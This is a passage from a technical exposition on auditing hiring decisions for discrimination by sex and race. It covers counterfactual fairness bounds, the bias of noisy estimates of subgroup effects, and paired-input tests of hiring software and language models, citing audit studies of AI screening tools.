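An auditor who wants one number instead of a range has to assume something about p, the share of people who would get an offer either way.

One option is to assume that all effects within a subgroup have the same sign. If no type 1 applicant would lose an offer by being a man, and no type 2 applicant would lose one by being a woman, the share of applicants who would have been decided differently is exactly 20 percent, the lower bound. The same assumption cannot hold for the whole population, because the trained rule has effects of +0.2 in one subgroup and −0.2 in the other. If it did hold, a zero average would mean that no applicant would have been decided differently, which would clear the employer without checking the subgroups.

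We cannot confirm from acceptance rates that effects have the same sign for everyone in a subgroup. Assuming they do is plausible for a program that adds points to every man's score, but much less plausible for a company with many interviewers, some of whom may favour men and others women for the same type of job.

A weaker assumption limits how many exceptions there can be. Kallus mentions earlier work that assumes a known maximum for the share harmed. If at most 5 percent of each type have an effect opposite to the average for that type, the share decided differently lies between 20 and 30 percent, because each percentage point of exceptions adds two percentage points to that share. The auditor still has to justify the 5 percent limit, but readers can see how much the result depends on it.

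A full structural model, with an equation for every variable, implies an answer for each individual, but choosing the model is difficult. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives two models that agree on all observations and experiments. Yet the probability that a person with a positive outcome would have had a negative one under the other treatment is 1 in one model and 0 in the other.

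The two joint tables above are an example of this, since both reproduce the acceptance rates exactly. In one model, 30 percent of applicants always get an offer and 70 percent never do, so an accepted man would certainly have got an offer as a woman. In the other, 30 percent get an offer only as men, 30 percent only as women, and 40 percent never, so an accepted man would certainly not have got an offer as a woman.

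Less extreme models give intermediate results. In Silva's test-score example, an employer accepts the top 30 percent of each sex, and the share of people who would have been decided differently depends on the correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores. The share is 0 if ρ is 1, about 29 percent if ρ is 0.5, 42 percent if ρ is 0, and 60 percent if ρ is −1.

Makhlouf and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that the whole model is available, including its unobserved variables. The statistician Philip Dawid has a more basic objection, which Beckers discusses. If each person's response under both treatments is a fixed attribute, then anyone who could measure that attribute could predict the outcome without error. Dawid considers this kind of determinism an odd foundation for a theory of causes.

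Beckers agrees with Dawid about determinism but thinks that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities. If a model lists every real cause of a decision, any remaining variation is pure chance. Nothing real then connects the draw that happened with the draw that would have happened, so Beckers treats them as independent. Dawid and several others had suggested the same assumption. Under this assumption, the trained rule would have decided exactly 44 percent of people differently.

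That figure depends on the list of causes being complete. If the employer also looked at references that the auditor did not record, the remaining variation is not pure chance and there is no reason to expect independence. Beckers accepts that complete lists are hard to find in practice and names computer programs as one of the main exceptions. But a program's "random" number usually comes from a deterministic calculation, so it arguably belongs on the list too. If the number would have been the same whatever the applicant's sex, adding it brings the share back down to 20 percent.

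An auditor can settle the matter for software by finding out how the program produces its numbers. With human interviewers, the auditor would need to know how each interviewer would have responded to every applicant if that applicant had been the other sex, which is what the model was supposed to determine.

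## Estimating the average size of subgroup effects

The lower bound of 20 percent for the trained rule equals the mean absolute subgroup effect, E|τ(X)|. This number is identified under the usual assumptions, unlike the share decided differently. But the auditor calculated it from the true acceptance rates. When the rates are estimated from a limited sample, the same calculation tends to overestimate the effect, and the error is largest when the rule is fair.

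### Why noise adds up

The plug-in estimate takes the estimated effect in each subgroup, drops any minus signs and averages the results. Suppose 5,000 people apply to an employer who accepts 30 percent of applicants whatever their sex. They fall into 50 subgroups of 50 men and 50 women, and every subgroup effect is zero. The estimated effect in each subgroup has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.092

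About half the estimates will be positive and half negative, so they largely cancel in the average effect, which has a standard error of only 0.013. The plug-in estimate averages their absolute values, which cannot cancel. The mean size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error, so the plug-in estimate will be about 0.073. The auditor would report that sex typically shifts acceptance rates by seven percentage points at a company where it has no effect. Repeating the study would not reveal the mistake, because the estimate varies by only about 0.008 from one sample to the next.

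The size of the error depends on how finely the auditor divides the applicants. For the same 5,000 people and the same fair employer:

| Subgroups | Men in each (and as many women) | Standard error in each | Typical plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.205 | 0.16 |

An auditor needs fine subgroups to find effects that cancel, but finer subgroups also increase the unfairness that the plug-in estimate shows when there is none. The auditor would need about 270,000 applicants to bring this error down to 0.01 with 50 subgroups.

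Noise inflates the plug-in estimate much less when the effects are large. If half the subgroups had an effect of +0.2 and half −0.2, noise would seldom change the sign of a subgroup's estimate, and the plug-in estimate would average 0.201. With effects of +0.05 and −0.05, it would average 0.084, which is hard to distinguish from the average of 0.073 for a fair employer.

### Subtracting the noise

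The right amount to subtract from the estimate depends on how many effects are near zero, which an auditor does not know. Subtracting 0.073 works when every effect is zero, but when the true figure is 0.2, it lowers an estimate of 0.201 to about 0.13.

The two figures are still useful together because, on average, the true value is no higher than the raw figure and no lower than the corrected one. This is because noise with a mean of zero can raise the expected size of an estimate but not lower it, and can raise it by no more than the mean size of the noise. Owusu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Integrated Pairwise-Difference Functionals of Kernel Estimators*, proves a result of this kind for a quantity closely related to the mean absolute effect, the average absolute difference between the effects in two subgroups. Ordinary confidence intervals work for this quantity if hardly any of the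 differences are zero. They can fail if a sizeable share are exactly zero, so Owusu proposes an interval that runs from below the corrected figure to above the raw one.

Owusu applies the method to 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. The effect of eligibility on a household's net financial assets varied with income by about $2,700, which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The variation with age was not distinguishable from zero, although a separate test had found that the effect does vary with age. The data were sufficient to detect the variation with age but not to measure its size.

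### What the kink rules out

Suppose the estimated effect in a subgroup follows a bell curve centred on the true effect τ. Then no unbiased estimator of |τ| exists. Any estimator is a function of the estimated effect, and its expected value is an average of that function, weighted by the bell curve. The weights change smoothly as τ changes, so the expected value does too. But the slope of |τ| jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so the expected value cannot equal |τ| for every τ.

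*Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2009) extends this argument to large samples. If the target has a kink, every estimator remains biased for some true values within a few standard errors of the kink. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side relies on the errors having the same distribution for all true values in that region, which is also impossible. Repeated corrections can make the bias arbitrarily small, but a 1989 theorem cited in the paper shows that the variance grows without limit as the bias goes to zero, even for true values far from the kink.

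An auditor averages over many subgroups, so the error in the average depends on how many subgroups have effects that are small compared with the noise, and at a fair company all of them do.

### How slowly the error shrinks

Cai and Low (2011), in *Testing composite hypotheses, Hermite polynomials and optimal estimation of a nonsmooth functional*, worked out the best accuracy any method can guarantee when estimating the mean absolute value of n unknown numbers. The statistician observes each number once, with bell-curve noise that has a standard deviation of 1. For the auditor, n is the number of subgroups, and each subgroup's effect is measured in units of its standard error.

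The ordinary mean of the n numbers has a squared error of 1/n, so four times as many subgroups halve the typical error. For the mean of the absolute values, the best guaranteed squared error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. Halving the typical error then requires log n to quadruple, which means going from 50 subgroups to 50⁴, or 6.25 million. Knowing that all the numbers lie between −M and M helps only a little. The best squared error is then approximately

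(0.28 · M · log log n / log n)²

and going from 50 to 6.25 million again roughly halves the typical error.

Making subgroups larger reduces the error in the final figure much more than adding subgroups does, because that error is proportional to the standard error within each subgroup. Quadrupling the number of applicants in each subgroup halves both. If no more applicants are available, the auditor can merge subgroups, but this can hide opposite effects within them.

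The logarithm comes from the way the best estimators deal with the kink. Although |τ| has no unbiased estimator, every whole-number power of τ has one. Cai and Low therefore replace the absolute value with a polynomial and estimate it term by term. A polynomial of higher degree fits the kink more closely, but high powers of a noisy estimate are extremely noisy, so the degree can grow only slightly more slowly than log n. For 50 subgroups, their formula gives a degree between 2 and 3. The best polynomial of degree 2 is

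|τ| ≈ τ²/M + M/8

which is never off by more than M/8 when τ is between −M and M. At this sample size, the sophisticated method amounts to little more than estimating the mean squared effect.

When there is no limit on the size of the effects, Cai and Low use the polynomial only for subgroups whose estimates are small, and the plain absolute value for the others. They also show that if no more than about √n of the n effects differ from zero, and nobody knows which, no method can reliably estimate their average size, however large n is. With 50 subgroups, the threshold is about seven. This could apply to an employer who discriminates in only a handful of job categories.

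Some characteristics, such as age, vary continuously, and the effect of sex may change gradually along them. Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny (1996), in *On Estimation of Non-Smooth Functionals*, study an idealised version of this problem, in which the statistician observes a whole curve with noise. If r measures the smoothness of the curve, the error in estimating the curve itself shrinks like n^(−r/(2r+1)). Their estimator of its mean absolute value has an error that shrinks like

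(n log n)^(−r/(2r+1))

So finding the average size of the effect is almost as hard as finding the effect at every age. If we assume only that the curve's slope is limited (r = 1), halving the error takes nearly eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Lepski and colleagues call the logarithmic gain "unessential for practical application". They could not rule out a slightly faster method, but *On Estimation of Lr-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2017) proves that their rate is the best possible for a slightly broader class of curves.

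Lepski and colleagues also show that averages of even powers are much easier to estimate. The square has no kink, and for a reasonably smooth curve the error in the estimated mean square shrinks like 1/√n.

### Squaring the effects instead

Squaring also prevents cancellation, and the auditor can correct the mean squared effect, v = E[τ(X)²], for noise without knowing how many effects are near zero. If d is the estimated effect in a subgroup and s its standard error, then

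E[d²] = τ² + s²

whatever τ is. Subtracting an unbiased estimate of s² from each d² and averaging over the subgroups gives an unbiased estimate of v. For the fair employer, the raw mean of d² is about 0.0084 and the average noise variance is also 0.0084, so the corrected estimate is zero on average, give or take 0.0017.

Another way to remove the noise is to split the men and the women in each subgroup into random halves, estimate the effect in each half and multiply the two estimates. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, the product is

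(τ + e₁)(τ + e₂) = τ² + τe₁ + τe₂ + e₁e₂

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms also average zero. When there are no true effects, the estimate from a single split is about 1.4 times as noisy as the one from subtraction. Averaging over every possible split gives exactly the same answer as subtraction. Kline and colleagues used both methods to measure how much discrimination varied between companies.

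The mean squared effect puts limits on the mean absolute effect. The variance of |τ(X)| is v − (E|τ(X)|)². A variance cannot be negative, so E|τ(X)| is at most √v. If no effect is larger than M, then τ² is at most M·|τ| in every subgroup, and averaging gives v ≤ M·E|τ(X)|. Together,

v/M ≤ E|τ(X)| ≤ √v

M = 1 is always valid, since acceptance rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, but a smaller M gives a higher and more useful lower limit. For the rule with effects of +0.2 and −0.2, v is 0.04. With M = 0.2 both limits equal 0.2, and with M = 1 the range is 0.04 to 0.2. If only half the subgroups had such effects and the rest had none, v would be 0.02, the true value would be 0.10, and the range with M = 0.2 would be 0.10 to 0.14.

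The square root is very steep near zero, so a chance error of 0.0017 in v can become an error of 0.041 in √v. The auditor should therefore calculate a confidence limit for v and take the square root of that limit. If the corrected estimate for the 5,000 applicants is exactly zero, the 95 percent upper limit on √v is about 0.06. The auditor can then rule out a mean absolute effect above six points, but not one of three or four points.

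### Taking the sign from other applicants

In the plug-in estimate, one error affects both the size and the sign of an estimated effect. Kallus avoids this by determining the sign from other people's records. The method estimates the lower bound on the share of people whom a switch between treatments would harm, but it also gives the mean absolute effect, because for any number t

|t| = t − 2·min(t, 0)

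If t is 0.2, the last term is zero. If t is −0.2, the formula gives −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. Averaging over applicants,

mean absolute subgroup effect = average effect + 2 · E[max(−τ(X), 0)]

The last expected value is Kallus's lower bound, so when the average effect is zero, the mean absolute effect is simply twice that bound.

The whole calculation works like this:

1. Divide the applicants at random into several parts, say five, and set one part aside.
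2. Use the other four to estimate the share of men p(x), the acceptance rates of men and women, μ(x, 1) and μ(x, 0), and the sign of τ(x).
3. Give each applicant in the part set aside a score. For a man it is μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0) + (Y − μ(x, 1))/p(x), and for a woman it is μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0) − (Y − μ(x, 0))/(1 − p(x)).
4. Reverse the sign of the score if the estimated effect for that applicant's subgroup is zero or negative.
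5. Do the same for the other four parts and average all the scores. Their standard deviation divided by √n serves as the standard error.

The last term in each score corrects errors in the estimated rates. Suppose a subgroup has equal numbers of men and women, and step 2 estimates acceptance rates of 40 percent for men and 20 percent for women. A man who got an offer then scores 0.2 + 0.6/0.5 = 1.4, and a rejected man scores −0.6. If the men's true rate is 50 percent and the women's estimated rate is correct, the men's scores average 0.4 and the women's scores average 0.2. The overall mean is then 0.3, which is the true effect, instead of the estimated 0.2.

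With the fair employer, the signs in step 4 are as good as coin tosses, but they have nothing to do with the errors in the scores they multiply. The scores therefore average zero. When there are real effects, a wrong sign turns a contribution of |τ| into −|τ|. This makes the estimate too low, though wrong signs are most common where τ is small and they do little harm. The table shows what the methods give on average for the 50 subgroups, if half the effects are positive, half are negative and all are the same size:

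| True size | Plug-in | Plug-in minus noise | Kallus, five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.129 | 0.191 |

Kallus proves that the underestimate becomes negligible in large samples if not too many effects are close to zero without being zero. The precise condition is that, for some t₀ > 0 and α,

P(0 < |τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/t₀)^α for every t > 0

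With a fixed list of subgroups, there is a smallest non-zero effect, so α can be infinite, and with enough data the auditor will get the sign of every non-zero effect right. If the effects vary continuously with a bounded density near zero, α is 1. The errors in the estimates of p(x) and the acceptance rates must also shrink as the sample grows, but any rate faster than n^(−1/4) is enough. If the auditor knows p(x), as in an experiment with randomly assigned names, the estimated acceptance rates only have to converge to the true ones.

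### When many effects are exactly zero

The condition on small effects leaves out effects of exactly zero, for which neither sign is wrong. But Kallus's proof that the confidence intervals are valid also requires the estimated effect to be exactly zero wherever the true effect is, which rarely happens with real data. The proof that no other method is more precise assumes that no effects are exactly zero. These assumptions are reasonable if effects vary continuously, but they are least reasonable for a fair rule.

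In the example, each of the five parts gets its signs from the other four, so errors in different parts are correlated. For the fair employer, this makes the true standard error about 1.4 times the reported one. A nominal 95 percent interval would include zero only about 84 percent of the time, and about 8 percent of audits, instead of the intended 2.5 percent, would wrongly find a positive mean absolute effect.

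An auditor can avoid this overestimate by using half the applicants to determine the signs and the other half to calculate the average, without swapping the halves. Once the signs are fixed, the estimate is an ordinary average, and its expected value cannot exceed the true mean absolute effect. Because each step uses only half the applicants, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all of them, and the auditor gets more signs wrong.

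Kallus's method can also work when some of its models are inaccurate. If the signs are right, the estimate still approaches the correct value when either p(x) or the acceptance rates are wrong, but not both. If the signs are wrong too, the estimate of the lower bound becomes too small, and only sampling error can make it too large. In the randomised French employment experiment, Kallus knew the equivalent of p(x) and could use simple linear regressions for everything else.

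A plug-in estimate lacks this protection because its errors depend directly on the fitted model. A flexible model that shrinks small effects towards zero may underestimate unfairness, whereas the subgroup averages above overestimated it. A large estimate from Kallus's method is therefore good evidence that a rule treats men and women differently in some subgroups, but a small one may only mean that the signs of the effects were hard to learn.

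### Smoothing the kink

Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, try to get valid intervals even when many effects are exactly zero. They want to know how well people would do if each received the treatment that works best for people like them, so they have to average the larger of two estimated outcomes. This has the same kink, since

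|a − b| = 2·max(a, b) − a − b

They replace the maximum with a weighted average of a and b that favours the larger one, with weights proportional to exp(k·a) and exp(k·b). The number k sets the sharpness. Putting this into the formula replaces |τ| with

τ · tanh(kτ/2)

which is smooth, equals zero when τ is zero and is close to |τ| when τ is large compared with 1/k. With k = 50, an effect of 0.2 counts as 0.2 and an effect of 0.05 as 0.042.

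An older smoother replaces the maximum of a and b with log(exp(k·a) + exp(k·b))/k, which is too large by log(2)/k when a and b are equal. For the mean absolute effect, this would add 0.028 in every subgroup with no effect when k is 50. Whitehouse and colleagues show that this bias is generally too large for valid intervals around the true value. The bias of their own smoother disappears quickly enough as k grows, under a condition like Kallus's on small non-zero effects. The condition allows any number of effects to be exactly zero.

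The guarantee applies to a fixed set of effects as the sample grows. It is consistent with Hirano and Porter's impossibility result, which concerns effects so small that they are barely distinguishable from zero in the available sample.

The method also needs accurate estimates of the acceptance rates. Roughly, k times their squared error must be small compared with 1/√n. For the 5,000 applicants, 1/√n is 0.014 and the squared error in a subgroup effect is about 0.0084. Even k = 1.7 would be too large, since the product is already about 0.014. At that value, an effect of 0.2 would count as only 0.034, because τ·tanh(kτ/2) is close to kτ²/2 when kτ is small. With samples of this size, the smoothed measure is again roughly proportional to the squared effect.

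For 50 subgroups of 100 people, a range is more informative. The auditor can get a lower limit by learning the sign of each subgroup's effect from half the applicants and using those signs to average the effects in the other half, and an upper limit from the mean squared effect of all 5,000. With one-sided 95 percent limits, the range would typically be zero to about 0.06 for the fair employer and about 0.15 to 0.22 for an employer with effects of +0.2 and −0.2, although the average effect would be close to zero for both.

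## Testing a model by changing the attribute in its input

Records hold one decision per person because an employer normally decides on each application once. An auditor who can run the hiring software, and not just read its past decisions, can submit a woman's application, change the entry for sex, submit it again and compare the results. This comparison measures the direct effect of sex, since everything else in the file stays the same. Repeating this for each application lets the auditor count the people in each cell of the joint table, whereas records only give bounds on those counts.

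### Running each application twice

A paired test has four steps:

1. Collect applications like those the software will handle.
2. Make a copy of each that differs only in the sensitive attribute, or in a signal of it such as the first name. Titles and pronouns have to match.
3. Run the two versions separately, with the same instructions and settings.
4. For each pair, subtract the result for the woman's version from the result for the man's.

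The auditor should report the average difference, the mean absolute difference and the number of pairs that changed in each direction. If b of n applications get an offer only when the applicant is presented as a man, and c only when presented as a woman, the average difference is (b − c)/n. The share decided differently, which auditors often call the flip rate, is (b + c)/n. For yes-or-no decisions, this is also the mean absolute difference. For scores, the equivalent is the mean absolute score difference, which *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses for software that grades call-centre staff.

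Suppose the rule trained on the 1,000 applicants runs as a program that gives each application a random number, and that the number does not depend on sex. A paired test would typically find:

| | Pairs | Offer only as a man | Offer only as a woman | Average difference | Share decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 500 | 100 | 0 | +0.2 | 20% |
| Type 2 | 500 | 0 | 100 | −0.2 | 20% |
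| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20% |

The average is zero, but 200 decisions depend on sex. From records alone, the auditor could only say that the share of such decisions was between 20 and 60 percent. The test also detects effects that cancel within a type. If a program judged type 2 men on references and type 2 women on test scores, paired runs would show that about 105 applicants get an offer only as men and about 105 only as women.

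If a program always gives the same output for the same input, one decision that changes when only sex is changed proves that sex has a direct effect on somebody. Software engineers automate the search for such cases because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) mentions a data set with 19 characteristics and about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs. It gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 and changes its answer when the person's age is changed from 23 to 33. The number of cases found depends on how thorough the search is, so it does not show how common they are among real applicants.

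### Answers that change when nothing has changed

Some hiring software uses language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application can get an offer on one run and a rejection on the next.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's medical decisions change when its input stays the same. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared the runs in pairs. The model's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care, but 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, where the model had no criteria to follow. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero eliminated the differences in three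 of the four models run locally, but not in a model hosted elsewhere.

A simple count of changed decisions would blame all of this on sex. Let p₀ be the chance that an application gets an offer as a woman's and p₁ the chance that it gets one as a man's. If the auditor runs each version once, independently, the chance that the two decisions differ is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

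Each term in square brackets is the chance that two runs on the same version of the input disagree. The average of these terms is the disagreement due to noise, and changing the sex adds only the square of its effect to that average.

If the trained rule draws a new random number for every run, the chances are 20 and 40 percent. Two runs of the version with the lower chance disagree 32 percent of the time, and two runs of the other disagree 48 percent, for an average of 40 percent. Changing sex adds the square of the difference between the two chances, 0.2², or 4 points, which gives the 44 percent calculated earlier for independent draws.

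Because the share of changed decisions rises with the square of the effect, a share no higher than the noise is not evidence of fairness. If sex shifts everyone's chances by ten percentage points, it adds only one point to the share. The auditor also has to measure the noise in both versions. An auditor who measured it only in the men's version of type 1 applications would get 48 percent and conclude that changing the applicant's sex altered fewer decisions than leaving it unchanged.

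Subtracting the disagreement between identical inputs, averaged over the two versions, leaves the mean squared effect, here 0.04.

We can also estimate p₀ and p₁ for every application by running each version many times, but taking the absolute value of the estimated differences brings back the upward bias that affects small subgroups. If a fair program gives an applicant a 30 percent chance either way, the two estimates will typically differ by about 16 percentage points after ten runs of each version and by about five after 100.

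Multiplying two independent estimates avoids this, as it did when the auditor split each subgroup in half. Here the auditor runs each version twice and multiplies the difference between the first runs by the difference between the second runs. The average of these products estimates the mean squared effect. For the 1,000 applicants, which would take 4,000 runs, it would be about 0.04, with a standard error of 0.014. For a fair program, the products would average zero.

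*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) uses the same kind of repetition to study human employers. Researchers can't send an employer the same application twice and expect a fresh decision, but they can send each job several applications, some with white-sounding names and some with Black-sounding names. In three such experiments, the standard deviation of the callback gap across jobs averaged roughly twice the mean gap.

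Some models also reveal the probability of each possible answer, so one run of each version is enough to compare p₀ and p₁. If the company withholds the probabilities, the auditor may still be able to fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared patients using the same case and seed, which limits differences caused only by random sampling.

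Whatever the method, the auditor should test the model with the settings the employer uses, because settings can affect the results. When Bellibatlu and colleagues used the majority of five answers instead of a single answer, disagreement fell by 39 percent.

### Comparing a change of sex with a change of wording

Even without randomness, a small change in wording can change a language model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent. They argue that the 14.9 percent figure therefore does not show any special sensitivity to sex.

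Correcting for randomness does not solve this problem. In another data set, Yang and colleagues changed either patients' sex or their writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the answers changed more than they did between identical runs. But in 12 of those 14, the change was not clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. The amount matters because longer edits change more answers.

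A paraphrase is a good comparison for testing whether a model reacts to sex in particular. That comparison is less relevant to an applicant who would have got an offer under a man's name, because her rejection is just as real even if rewording a sentence would also have reversed it. Her case resembles that of the company that loses customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by six, where the cause is real but arbitrary.

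Using several names for each sex helps to show whether the program is reacting to the applicant's sex or to a particular name. If changing Anna to either Peter or Laura reverses a decision, the program is reacting to the name and not necessarily to the applicant's sex.

### What audits of language models have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, counted changed decisions in both directions. For each of 6,006 US job postings, they created four pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively white or a distinctively Black name. Fourteen models then decided which applicants should get a phone interview, giving 24,024 pairs per model. These four models show how little the average gap reveals about the number of changes:

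| Model | Average gap in favour of white names | Yes only with the white name | Yes only with the Black name | Pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 points | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 points | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 points | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names, but GPT-oss-120b, which had no significant gap, changed twice as many decisions. Gemma-4-31B significantly favoured Black names but changed the fewest decisions of all 14 models. The results for sex were similar. Across 48,048 pairs, Gemini-2.5-flash had an average gap of −0.03 points, but its decision was yes for 1,873 applicants only as men and for 1,886 only as women.

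Gao and colleagues tested for bias with McNemar's test, which is standard for paired decisions. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), so it is close to zero whenever b and c are nearly equal, however large they are. The test can show that the average effect is not zero, but it cannot detect individual effects that cancel each other out.

We also can't tell from the counts how many applicants lost out because of race. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, but they may not have been. Random variation would also produce similar numbers of changes in each direction.

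Most of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 changes probably came from randomness, or from reactions to particular names and profiles, rather than from a consistent preference for white names in some postings and Black names in others. Such a preference would tend to make the four pairs for the same posting change in the same direction, which would widen the confidence interval around the average. If the 24,024 pairs were unrelated, the 95 percent interval would extend 0.34 points on either side of the average. The published interval, which allows for links between pairs, is almost the same width, running from −0.48 to +0.21. It would have been about a fifth wider if the true gap had varied between postings with a standard deviation of ten points. Running the same pairs again would show how many of the changes were random.

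*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports consistent preferences by occupation. Six models read 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website and chose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each. The models tended to choose men for construction and women for personal care. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for half of the jobs, which made the average gap zero.

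An index of how unevenly the models distributed men and women across occupations still ranged from 21 to 38 percent. When the overall split between men and women is equal, this index equals the mean absolute subgroup effect across occupations. At 38 percent, the average split within an occupation is about 69 to 31. Chance could account for only about four points of the index, because each occupation has many advertisements.

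But a forced choice makes the model favour one sex for every job, even if it would have accepted both candidates. The order of the titles can also affect the choice. Reversing "Mr." and "Ms." raised the share of women chosen by one model, Ministral, from 1 percent to almost 100 percent, though it barely affected Llama-3.1. Running the two applications separately avoids both problems.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found that candidates' scores often changed when the names on their résumés changed, but in no consistent direction. A language model summarised each résumé under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and sex, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the sentence evaluating the candidate's fit for the job, the average scores did not differ significantly between groups.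 Yet in 57 percent of the 5,000 sets of eight, the scores were not all the same, and in 14 percent they differed by at least two points.

Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability". They also compared how much the wording of summaries varied when they changed the name and when they repeated a run with the same name. Of the cases where a new name made an unusually large difference, 72 to 88 percent were also unusually unstable when the name stayed the same. They suggest using repeated runs to find such cases and sending them to a person for review.

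Other audits leave out either the size or the direction of individual changes:

- Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant, and the average callback gap was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. They report only averages, so opposite effects could exist among the 12 basic profiles in each field.
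- Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested mainly one model, Gemma-3-12B, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. They report equal approval rates for Black and white names, which is again a comparison of averages.
- Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models in ten fields, including hiring and lending. Changing names or other demographic details changed 2.2 percent of decisions, compared with about 5 percent for trivial edits such as punctuation. They do not give the direction of the changes.

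### What else a new name changes

A name can suggest a person's age, social class or country of origin as well as their race and sex. If changing the name changes a program's output, the test does not show which of these caused the change. Kline and Walters note that this ambiguity may not help an employer in court. Even if a racially distinctive name matters only because it suggests something about the applicant's parents, a court would probably see that explanation as a pretext.

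A zero average effect from changing a name is also ambiguous, because the model may not associate the name strongly with a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names made little or no difference to the average answers for Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap between Black and white users also depended on the signal.

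Stating the applicant's race or sex removes the ambiguity, but it may also make a model answer more carefully than usual, as Young and Matthews point out. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time. Submitting one application at a time probably makes the test less obvious.

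The results also apply only to the instructions tested. Tripathy and Buckmann had another AI system revise the mortgage model's instructions. Some of its revisions produced significant bias against applicants with Black-sounding names, even though they contained no explicit request for biased decisions.

### Effects that reached the file earlier

A program that never receives an applicant's sex will pass every test that changes only sex. It may still disadvantage women because of their schooling, previous jobs or number of children, which their sex may have influenced before they applied.

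The woman in the construction example has one child but would have had two as a man. A paired test changes only her sex. If the route through children is also unfair, the second version of her file should also change the number of children to two. The auditor can easily run the program on that version, but the claim that she would have had two children comes from a causal model of people's lives, and testing the program cannot confirm it.

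*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using a language model to make the changes. One set of pairs changes only the sensitive attribute. In the other, the language model also changes any characteristics it predicts the attribute would have affected. It has no causal rules to follow, so the result depends on its assumptions about the effects of sex or race, which may be wrong.

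An auditor doesn't always need to know how many children a woman would have had if she were a man. If the program makes the same decision whether her file lists her as a woman or a man, with any number of children from zero to three, then being a man would not have changed her result, either directly or through the number of children, as long as that number was no more than three. If the decision does change for some of these inputs, the auditor needs a causal model to say whether it would have changed for her.

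## Training a decision rule to have no effect on any individual

A developer can try to prevent unfair effects while building a hiring rule instead of looking for them afterwards. Training for a zero average effect is not enough, since the resulting rule had an effect of +0.2 on some of the 1,000 applicants and −0.2 on others. Stricter methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about how sex affects people's characteristics.

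### Leaving out whatever sex influences

The simplest method is to train the rule without sex or anything that sex influences. Kusner and colleagues prove that such a rule is counterfactually fair, because none of its inputs would change if the applicant's sex did. The developer has to know which characteristics sex influences, but not how strongly. In the hiring example, job type is the only input left. The employer's original rule accepted 30 percent of each type overall, so the new rule accepts 30 percent of everyone.

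If some pathways are fair, the developer can drop only the inputs on the unfair ones. For the construction job, the developer would drop sex and the number of children but keep strength and qualifications. Chikahara and colleagues object that dropping the number of children can reduce accuracy and do almost nothing for fairness, because sex may barely affect that number, and the number may mostly reflect something useful to the employer.

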